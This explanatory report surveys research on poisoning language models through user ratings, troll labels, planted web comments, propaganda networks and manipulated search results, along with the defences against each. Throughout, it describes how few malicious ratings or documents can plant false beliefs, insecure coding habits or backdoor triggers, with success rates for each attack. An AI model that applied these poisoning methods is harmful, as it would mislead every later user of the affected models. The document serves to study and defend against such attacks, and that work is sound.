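The filter separates trolls from helpers very well when each account has sent 30 messages, but when each has sent only one, it deletes exactly the same messages as removal by example. A troll can therefore avoid much of the filter by opening a new account for every few messages. The soft score has the same problem, because an account that has sent only one message has no others from which to calculate $g$.

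The developer could give new accounts a low starting value for $g$, but then the filter would delete many messages from honest newcomers. With a high starting value, it would keep more messages from trolls with new accounts. Alternatively, the developer could wait until an account has a longer record before training on anything it has sent. Trolls would then have to behave well for a while, and the model would learn more slowly from new users.

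### When users rate a language model's answers

Today's chatbots are more likely to learn from ratings than from safety labels, and ratings can change more than how politely a model responds. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, the attacker prompts the model for false answers and gives them a thumbs-up. Only the rating is malicious, because the text itself is well-formed.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to about 81%. The changes were in the model itself, so every later user would see them.

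Adding honest ratings hardly helped. When the attacker supplied 100 ratings and other users supplied 10,000, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. If this is right, having millions of ratings does not by itself protect a service from an attacker with a few hundred.

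The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most tests it went back to its original, correct answers about the animal and the news. Even when the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 ratings, only 16% of these answers were false. Inserting false answers directly into the training data made 93% of them false, so an attacker limited to prompts and votes is much less effective.

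Insecure code was an exception. After 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its free-form answers to coding tasks. The model could already write code without the check, and the researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

The result also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from single votes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, the figure was only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free answers. These effects are clearly smaller than those in the main experiments, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. All of the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, whose defences the researchers could not test.

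A developer could limit how many ratings from each account are used in training. With a limit of ten, an attacker who needs 200 ratings would need 20 accounts. This would give attackers a reason to coordinate many accounts, and Hillel and colleagues did not test such a limit.

### Coordinated accounts

Many filters treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith, so attackers who control enough accounts can cause the filters to flag honest users.

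Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users rate notes that other users attach to posts. One of its filters removes raters with a poor record. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested this filter with different shares of bad raters. The filter removed almost all of them until their share passed a critical level, then stopped removing them. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest, even while it still caught many of the bad ones.

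*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect in reports of a model's test scores. The researchers replaced up to half of 100 genuine reports with the same inflated score. When 50 were false, the filter kept all of them and only ten of the honest ones, so the false share rose from 50% to 83%. The filter favored the false reports because they were identical, while honest measurements vary a little. The experiment didn't involve training data, but a filter that rewards agreement among raters could fail in the same way.

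Some newer methods try to learn from hostile raters as well. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a program that learns a trust value for each rater while it learns the reward. The value is positive for raters who usually agree with the learned reward, close to zero for those whose ratings look random, and negative for those who consistently oppose it. The program reverses the ratings of raters with negative values, so a troll who always chooses the worse answer becomes as informative as a helpful rater.

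This works only if reliable raters outnumber hostile ones, as the study assumes. If trolls were the majority, the program could learn their preferences as the reward and reverse honest users' ratings. Such a method also has difficulty with a troll who is honest on most subjects but lies about one, because it gives each user a single trust value.

### Honest dissenters

An honest person who disagrees with most other raters can look exactly like a troll. For example, speakers of African American English may mark a post in their dialect as harmless when most annotators call it toxic. If they do this often, a filter that removes data by user will delete all their labels, and the classifier will become more biased against the dialect. The filter would then increase the dataset's bias even if no one attacked it.

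Estimating reliability more carefully does not necessarily solve this. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses the raters' reliability to estimate which answer is truly better, uses that estimate to update their reliability, and repeats the two steps. In training, it weights each comparison by how consistent and reliable its ratings are. This makes sense if the raters are trying to judge the same thing and some make more mistakes. But it assumes that each comparison has a single true preference, so a person with different values may look unreliable.

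*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether raters agree with themselves instead. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, or show the two answers in the opposite order. Raters whose choices keep changing get less weight, while those who consistently hold an unusual opinion keep theirs. The study considers several ways to combine the checks, including averaging the results, which lets a good one make up for a bad one, and using the lowest result, which disqualifies anyone who fails a single check.

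Checking whether users are self-consistent would expose SafetyMix's lazy troll, who often answers at random, but not the safe troll, who consistently marks everything as safe. This check protects dissenters, but only by letting determined trolls go undetected.

Some raters fit neither description. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that raters with sincere opinions can gain by misreporting them. Standard methods implicitly combine preferences much like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose a rater slightly prefers answer A to its main rival, B, and finds C terrible. Ranking B last, below C, takes points away from B and so helps A. The rater cares about the result and may be consistent, but the training data now contains a false preference.

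### Limiting the damage without identifying trolls

Judging ratings by the damage they could do avoids some of these problems. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who reverses up to $K$ of the $N$ ratings in a set of paired answers. They analyze simple models that score an answer by adding up weighted features.

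For such a model, let $v$ be the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the rejected one. Let $\sigma(z)$ be the probability that the current model gives to the rater's choice, and let $\beta$ be a fixed training setting. The rating contributes $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$ to the gradient, the quantity that determines the next change to the parameters. If an attacker reverses the rating, the contribution becomes $\beta\sigma(z)v$. The difference is

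$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v-\beta\,(\sigma(z)-1)\,v=\beta v.$$

The model's current prediction cancels out, so a developer can calculate the size of this change for every pair before training begins. The size is the same whichever answer won, so an attacker cannot hide a pair by reversing its rating. The defence deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible change. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

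Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and the attacker can reverse 100 ratings. If reversing the rating of each of the 100 most influential pairs changes that pair's gradient by 0.2, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.002. If the defence deletes these pairs and the largest remaining change is 0.05, the attacker can shift the average gradient by at most about 0.0005.

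But the deleted pairs contained useful information too, because their two answers differed most. By the formula Yang and colleagues prove, losing these pairs could itself shift the gradient by up to 0.0025. Together the two limits come to 0.003, more than the 0.002 without any defence. The actual loss may be much smaller, but this guarantee does not prove that deletion is better than doing nothing. In their experiments on three public datasets, deletion helped most when the attacker concentrated on the most influential pairs.

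The defence needs no information about the raters, so new accounts and honest dissenters pose no special problem. It does need an upper limit on the number of reversed ratings, which a developer would have to guess. The analysis covers only reversed ratings of existing pairs, not attackers who write new prompts, as they did in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

### Using a few trusted ratings

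Gaslight trolls and hostile majorities show that a developer sometimes needs information from outside the users' data. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) shows that if a system learns from several sources of feedback and most of them lie about certain kinds of cases, no way of combining their feedback can reveal the truth about those cases, even if the sources are honest about everything else. The gaslight trolls are an extreme example because they were half of the users but supplied all the labels for disguised abuse.

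The study also proves that the system can solve the problem by using outside audits to check the true answer in some cases. Its method learns when to trust each source. The part of the upper bound on its loss that depends on audits shrinks with the square root of the audit rate, so auditing four times as many cases halves it. This part grows with the complexity of the pattern of lies, not the number of lies. Trolls who always lie about one subject are therefore easier to handle than trolls whose lies follow a complicated rule.

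*CleanRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, on many unreliable ratings and corrects it with a few clean ones. Without the correction, reward models memorised errors in the ratings and gave some harmful answers inflated scores, which the chatbots then learned from. In a case study with two 8-billion-parameter models, chatbots trained with the corrected reward model refused requests designed to get around their safety training, while those trained with the other reward models complied. The case study covers only selected answers, so it cannot show how often this would happen, and trolls did not necessarily cause the errors in the ratings.

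The clean ratings have to cover the kinds of messages the trolls are lying about. In SafetyMix, 20 trusted labels for disguised abuse would have directly contradicted the gaslight trolls' ratings, whereas the same number for ordinary messages would have added little. Ju and colleagues suggest that committed users could supply such labels by judging doubtful messages, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism, but the researchers have not tested this.

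## How much slanted web text reaches a language model, and what does it change?

Slanted web text can influence a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. In training, a developer collects web pages and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web after a user asks a question and adds what it finds to the model's input. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters, so a page affects only the answers for which the search finds it.

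If a website takes down a false article, chatbots soon stop retrieving it, but the removal doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Chatbots also usually list retrieved pages as sources, which users can check, but they normally don't show which training text influenced an answer.

News reports often confuse training data with data a chatbot retrieves. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that articles from a propaganda network had entered the chatbots' training data. It was describing an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. But the audit's report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data". It is hard to tell from a chatbot's answers alone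 whether a claim came from training or retrieval.

### The Pravda network and its audits

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Pravda (Russian for "truth") as a coordinated network of more than 190 websites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. The sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood AI training data rather than attract human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

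Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims about the news in general. They repeated 18% of these in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025 (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for eleven chatbots at just over 28%.

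The doubling between 2024 and 2025 does not show that more propaganda entered the training data. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers gave chatbots access to the web that year and made them decline fewer questions. Chatbots that answer more questions have more chances to repeat false claims.

A test in July 2026 had more favourable results. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. Six popular chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026).

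The other quarter of the answers did not all repeat propaganda. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began accurately, contained some accurate analysis and reached the correct conclusion. One Meta AI answer, for example, did not count because it presented an invented magazine report as real and expressed doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph. The chatbots left false claims completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

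All 15 narratives were less than eight months old, and every chatbot could search the web, so the test probably measured retrieval much more than training.

### Do gaps in reliable coverage explain the repetition?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute NewsGuard's 33% figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard also counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

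In an April 2025 test, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, with four runs in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim. 8% cited a Pravda site, but only 1% cited one in support of a false claim.

Narrow questions produced all 34 citations of Pravda sites. NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and questions the researchers had based on very specific Pravda stories produced the other 20. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A search for a detail that only Pravda articles mention will return those articles.

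This explanation is convincing for retrieval, but it does not rule out manipulation. An attacker can look for a data void and fill it, or invent an event that no reliable source has covered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may already be targeting such gaps. The test also reveals little about training, because a model could learn a claim from a Pravda article and repeat it without citing anything.

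*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a much larger study, supports the view that repetition is uncommon. Greene and Shapiro tested five models with 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin propaganda even when the questions were drawn from it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models still cited Pravda sites occasionally. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions.

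### How little text retrieval needs

Low average rates can hide a serious weakness on particular subjects. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied programs that run many web searches and then write a report (*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, 2026). For many subjects, these programs kept returning to the same few pages, often on sites such as Reddit, where anyone can post.

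The researchers simulated changes to search results without altering any real website. Adding as few as 13 words to one result got an attacker's product or business mentioned in 38% to 51% of reports when the search returned the altered text. In a separate test with 460 questions about health supplements, changing one page led the program to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time. The researchers tested openly available systems but could not fully test OpenAI's and Google's.

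After an early version of the study became public, several online communities reported that people had posted material there to manipulate AI answers. One, a forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation practices. These posts could influence answers even if no model was trained on them.

### State media in training data

The training route is harder to study because developers of commercial models rarely publish their data, but researchers can examine public collections of web text.

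*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched the FineWeb collections for pages from state media, a category that here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share of these pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

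That rise seems to come mainly from a loss of independent pages rather than from growth in government propaganda. State media made up 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore went from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the recent fall to publishers that stopped web crawlers from collecting their pages. Publishers that block crawlers to protect their work may leave governments with a larger share of the news that can still be collected.

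The trend also depends on how the researchers classify outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels classify the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media supply a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Nearly 60% of the state media pages in those two languages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of those come from independent broadcasters.

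Counting pages by website misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for long shared passages instead. In CulturaX, another public collection, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

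Of the matching documents, 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked only those sites would miss most of the copied text. That 12% is about 0.2% of all the Chinese documents, the same share that Li, Haider and colleagues found by counting state media sites. The collections and definitions differ, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by further pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023, on Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, which may have made it easier to influence, but the researchers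 also repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits this result. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after both answers were translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. The researchers found similar differences in models that were new when the study was published in 2026.

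State media may not be the only cause, because people who write in Chinese may express more favourable views of China without any government involvement. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language if its press was less free. This correlation makes state control a more plausible explanation but does not prove it. Nobody outside the companies that train commercial models can compare one with a version trained without state media.

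### From a comment to the training set

An attacker without a network of websites can post comments on other people's. Graf and colleagues calculated the 0.13% chance that such a comment reaches a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment survives extraction}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}}\approx 0.0013$$

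Researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced the comments in saved copies of pages, a program that extracts a page's readable text kept 71.9% of the replacements.

The last probability, 5.5%, is the chance that a page passes all three filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. The researchers also examined advertisements, which do not offer an attacker the same opportunity because their text does not appear in the extracted pages.

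At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. To exceed Wikipedia's share of 0.067%, they would have to try a large part of the crawl.

Even 0.13% may be too high. The first probability includes every page with comments, but only about 23% of such pages in the researchers' survey accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the overall chance to about 0.03%. An attacker could create accounts, but some sites also have protections against automated posting that the simulation did not include. Graf and colleagues tested one set of filters, and other developers' filters could give a higher or lower figure.

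Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed odd triggers much more often than slanted opinions. Random characters survived in only 1.2% of the documents, while natural-sounding claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. When a backdoor paired a trigger with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of the documents and the harmful content in 70%.

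### How much later training removes

In Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival brands, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens promoted one brand, and the fine-tuning data contained only clean conversations and safety examples. The test used pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two brands were swapped. A model's score was how often it assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the promoted brand. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

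| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

After pretraining, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

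Fine-tuning generally removed more of the shift in the larger models, but even the largest is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models.

Waight and colleagues also gave their models standard post-training after training them on the Chinese articles, but the slant remained. This may be because the post-training was in English and the test questions were in Chinese. If so, fine-tuning in one language could leave a slant in another largely intact, but neither study tested this directly.

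Later training can also weaken backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the trigger's success rate, and the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

### Does the number or the share of bad documents matter?

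If the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of training text that is poisoned, an attacker has to supply more text as the training set grows, which makes large models hard to poison. A larger training set offers no protection if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a rare trigger that made the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

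The researchers put these documents directly into the training data. An attacker on the web would also have to get them past filters, which can often detect gibberish like that in part of each document. However, Souly and colleagues report that success also depended on the number of poisoned samples for a backdoor that makes a model switch languages and for one, planted during fine-tuning, that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

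Graf and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of poison also matters for brand preferences. They report the poison as a share of the training data, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount can be estimated from the share and the model's size. The table compares models trained on similar amounts of poison that made up very different shares of their data.

| Parameters | Poison rate (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining |
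|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | +17.6 |

The larger model had ten times as much clean text for each poisoned token, but the shift was almost the same. This is inferred from published figures, and Graf and colleagues do not report it. The larger model may have learned more from each example, which could have offset some of the dilution.

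The share matters more for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with larger amounts of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, approximately followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned tokens and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. If small changes in the data had only smooth effects on training, $a$ would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it varied with the model's size and the length of training.

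To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a much simpler statistical model in which rare, extreme examples carry some of the useful information. Limiting their influence reduces the harm from poison but also discards some of that information. The best compromise gives an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and $2-2/q$ when examples are plentiful, where a smaller $q$ means that extreme examples are more common.

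With $q=4$, for instance, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so reducing the poison to a tenth would cut the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. Small amounts of poison are therefore less harmful when data is abundant, at least in this simplified model.

These results do not contradict those of Souly and colleagues, because Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any backdoor worked. A few hundred documents can teach a model a narrow rule while barely changing its average performance.

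### Rare triggers and common opinions

A simple calculation suggests why triggers and opinions may behave differently. Suppose an attacker adds $k$ documents, and the training set contains $m$ genuine documents that bear on the same question. The attacker's share of the relevant text is

$$\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

An attacker who invents a trigger supplies all the text containing it, however large the training set is. If the target is a widely discussed opinion, the amount of genuine text about it grows with the training set. For example, 250 poisoned documents alongside 10,000 genuine ones on the same topic make up 2.4% of the total. In a training set ten times as large, there would be about 100,000 genuine documents, and the share of the same 250 poisoned ones would fall to 0.25%.

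This reasoning is an inference, and the brand experiment seems to contradict it. People write a lot about Boeing and Airbus, yet ten times as much clean text hardly reduced the effect. But the poison for each pair of brands was only 40 short questions and answers, which the models must have been trained on many times, and the test questions had the same form. Ordinary web pages may contain few direct comparisons of this kind, so the experiment may have been closer to planting a rare trigger than to changing how a model answers questions about a real public debate. A better test would keep the poison constant and vary the amount of genuine text on the same subject.

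If this reasoning is right, data voids are a weakness in both routes. A false claim about an obscure event has few competing accounts in a web search or a training set. The same may be true of political subjects in Uyghur or Belarusian, where a few state outlets already supply a noticeable part of the available text. Graf and colleagues also warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web text of smaller languages.

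## How is slanted web text filtered, and what does filtering cost?

Most of the steps developers use to filter web text only check whether a page is readable, original and in the right language, so a fluent page with a slanted message usually passes. Developers can also filter by source or message, but these filters miss much of the slanted text and remove some text they should keep.

### A current pipeline, step by step

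*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI prepared the data for an open language model. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2024. Graf and colleagues used filters from this project to estimate how many planted comments survive filtering.

| Step | What the program checks | Documents removed | Does fluent slanted text pass? |
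|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Banned sites and words in the web address | 1% of the original pool | Yes, unless the site is listed |
| Length, symbol and repetition rules | Counts of characters, words and repeated passages | 75% of the original pool | Yes |
| Line and sentence rules | Stock phrases, too many digits or capitals | 6% of the original pool | Yes |
| Language identification | Probability that the text is English | 2% of the original pool | Yes |
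| Deduplication | Matching text elsewhere in the collection | 75% of the remainder | Yes, but in fewer copies |
| Selection by topic and quality score | Subject, and resemblance to chosen examples | About two-thirds of the remainder | Often |

An address blocklist takes little compute because the program does not have to read the page. Olmo 3's lists target spam and adult sites, but some developers use broader ones. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-first model whose developers used UT1, a blocklist with a category for fake news.

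The rules on length, symbols and repetition remove most of the documents, but they don't filter by the views a page expresses. Neither does language identification, which keeps a page if a classifier gives it at least a 0.65 probability of being English.

Deduplication limits how often an attacker can repeat the same text. The program first deletes exact copies across the whole collection. To find near-copies, it splits each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and compares the sets of sequences, $A$ and $B$, from two documents:

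$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program calculates 286 numerical fingerprints for each document, in 26 groups of 11. Two documents share any given fingerprint with probability $J$. The program examines a pair more closely only if all 11 fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

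$$1-\left(1-J^{11}\right)^{26}.$$

The probability of detection is 90% for a similarity of 0.8 but only 1% for 0.5. The filter therefore removes most lightly edited copies but keeps all separately written articles with the same message. The developers searched for near-copies separately in each of 32 parts of the collection, so up to 32 versions of an article could remain, one in each part.

The quality classifier learned from two sets of examples. The good examples were mostly questions with helpful answers, including conversations with chatbots, and the bad ones were ordinary web pages. The classifier is a very simple one. In essence, it learns a score $s_i$ for each word, averages the scores over the $n$ words on a page and turns the average into a probability:

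$$p=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\Big)$$

A 37-word comment on a 1,000-word page contributes less than 4% of this average. This may help explain why Graf and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between pages with planted comments and pages with the original ones.

Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and drew more text from the higher levels, repeating some of it, rather than simply deleting everything below a certain score. A slanted page that reads like a clear explanation could therefore appear in the training data several times.

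The steps listed for Olmo 3's web text do not include a toxicity classifier, but other developers use one. *Apertus* (2025) lists toxicity filtering among the steps for an open multilingual model, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the same filters for that model's successor. Because a toxicity classifier scores only how abusive a text is, it can catch a troll's insults but is unlikely to flag polite propaganda.

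*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence on a web page that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a pretext for bringing in foreigners to gain votes. The sentence was impolite, yet two word lists and two toxicity classifiers all let it through. Three guard models, which developers normally use to screen a chatbot's conversations, all flagged it.

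A few developers also score the claims a page makes. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that rates every document for factual accuracy and safety, among other qualities, and keeps only those with high overall scores. Filtering for accuracy could remove false claims but not misleading selections of true ones.

### Blocking propaganda by site and by topic

The Latvian company Tilde filtered out Russian state propaganda when it built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers first blocked websites linked to propaganda, drawing on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator, which restricts access to such sites. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

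The developers then sorted the Russian documents by topic with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and treats each document as a mixture of those topics. They made 200 clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

This method catches propaganda on sites that nobody has listed, but it classifies text only by subject. An exiled Russian newspaper's report on the war uses many of the same words as a propaganda article, so the filter may delete both. The filter could also create a data void on the war in Russian.

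Programs that sort pages by topic also make mistakes. *Olmo 3* reports that its topic classifier had a precision and recall of about 79% for politics, so it missed about a fifth of political pages. Its recall for adult content was only 58%.

Tilde tested its model's grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, and people counted its language errors. These tests do not show whether the filtering made the model's answers less slanted.

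### Judging the source or the content

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) compared filters that judge the source with filters that judge the content. They chose twenty recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly harm the European Union. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral search query and one that used the propaganda's framing. Native speakers translated the queries into nine languages, and in January 2024 the researchers entered them in four search engines.

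Trained coders then judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported the narrative behind its query. Only 388 pages, or 18%, did. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore be right about 82% of the pages, which makes accuracy a poor measure. The researchers used the F1 score instead, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect filter and low if either precision or recall is low. The table shows results for English translations of the pages. SetFit is one of three classifiers that the researchers trained on the coders' labels. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4 are OpenAI language models that received instructions but no special training.

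| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of propaganda sites | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| SetFit | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the pages in their original languages, with an F1 of 0.73. The other two trained classifiers scored 0.47 and 0.51 on the translations.

The blocklist combined four public lists but missed 251 of the 388 pages that supported the narrative. A longer list of propaganda sites would not have helped much, because 69% of the missed pages were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that the sanctions were hurting Europe more than Russia. As Waight and colleagues found with scripted Chinese articles, a text's message can spread well beyond its original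 publisher. The blocklist also flagged many pages that did not support the narrative.

The trained classifiers did worse than the language models mainly because they had only 388 positive examples to learn from. They also read only the first 512 tokens of each page, but imposing the same limit on two of the language models lowered F1 by no more than 0.03.

The smaller language models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without supporting it, such as factual reports on Russia's law against "gay propaganda". Human coders also struggled with this distinction. When two coders disagreed, a third decided in 62% of cases that the page did not support the narrative. Agreement between coders was moderate (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so part of each model's measured error may come from doubtful labels.

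Filtering a training set would be harder than this test. The researchers told each model which narrative to look for, but a developer does not know every narrative in advance. Propaganda is also much rarer on the web as a whole than in search results for propaganda topics.

This rarity greatly lowers precision. GPT-5.4's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the pages that did not support a narrative. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 web pages support one. With the same error rates, the model would find 690 of them but also flag about 5,400 of the other 99,000, so only 11% of the deleted pages would be propaganda. The true figure would probably be higher, because a model is less likely to wrongly flag a recipe or a football report.

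Computing time is another obstacle. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication, and they replaced a topic classifier of only 140 million parameters with a simpler one to save computing time. Running a leading language model on every page would take far more computation. A developer could use the blocklist and a small classifier to choose which pages to run the language model on, but this first selection could miss propaganda on a mainstream site.

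### Filtering comments by where they come from

Most filters judge a web page as a whole, even though its owner may have written the article and a stranger may have written the comments. Graf and colleagues propose three measures that would account for the different authors, but they have not tested any of these measures.

Comment-aware extraction would separate a page's comments from its article, so the developer could discard the comments or filter them more strictly. Discarding them would stop the attack whenever the extraction program recognised the comment section, but it would also remove honest discussion, including readers' corrections of a slanted article.

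Provenance weighting would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Suppose a planted comment normally has a probability $p$ of reaching the training set, and the developer keeps only a fraction $w$ of these pages, chosen at random. To get $n$ comments into the data, an attacker would on average have to try

$$\frac{n}{p\,w}$$

pages. If the developer keeps half of the pages, the roughly 190,000 attempts needed to plant 250 documents become about 385,000. The attack is then twice as expensive, but the developer also loses half of the honest text on these pages.

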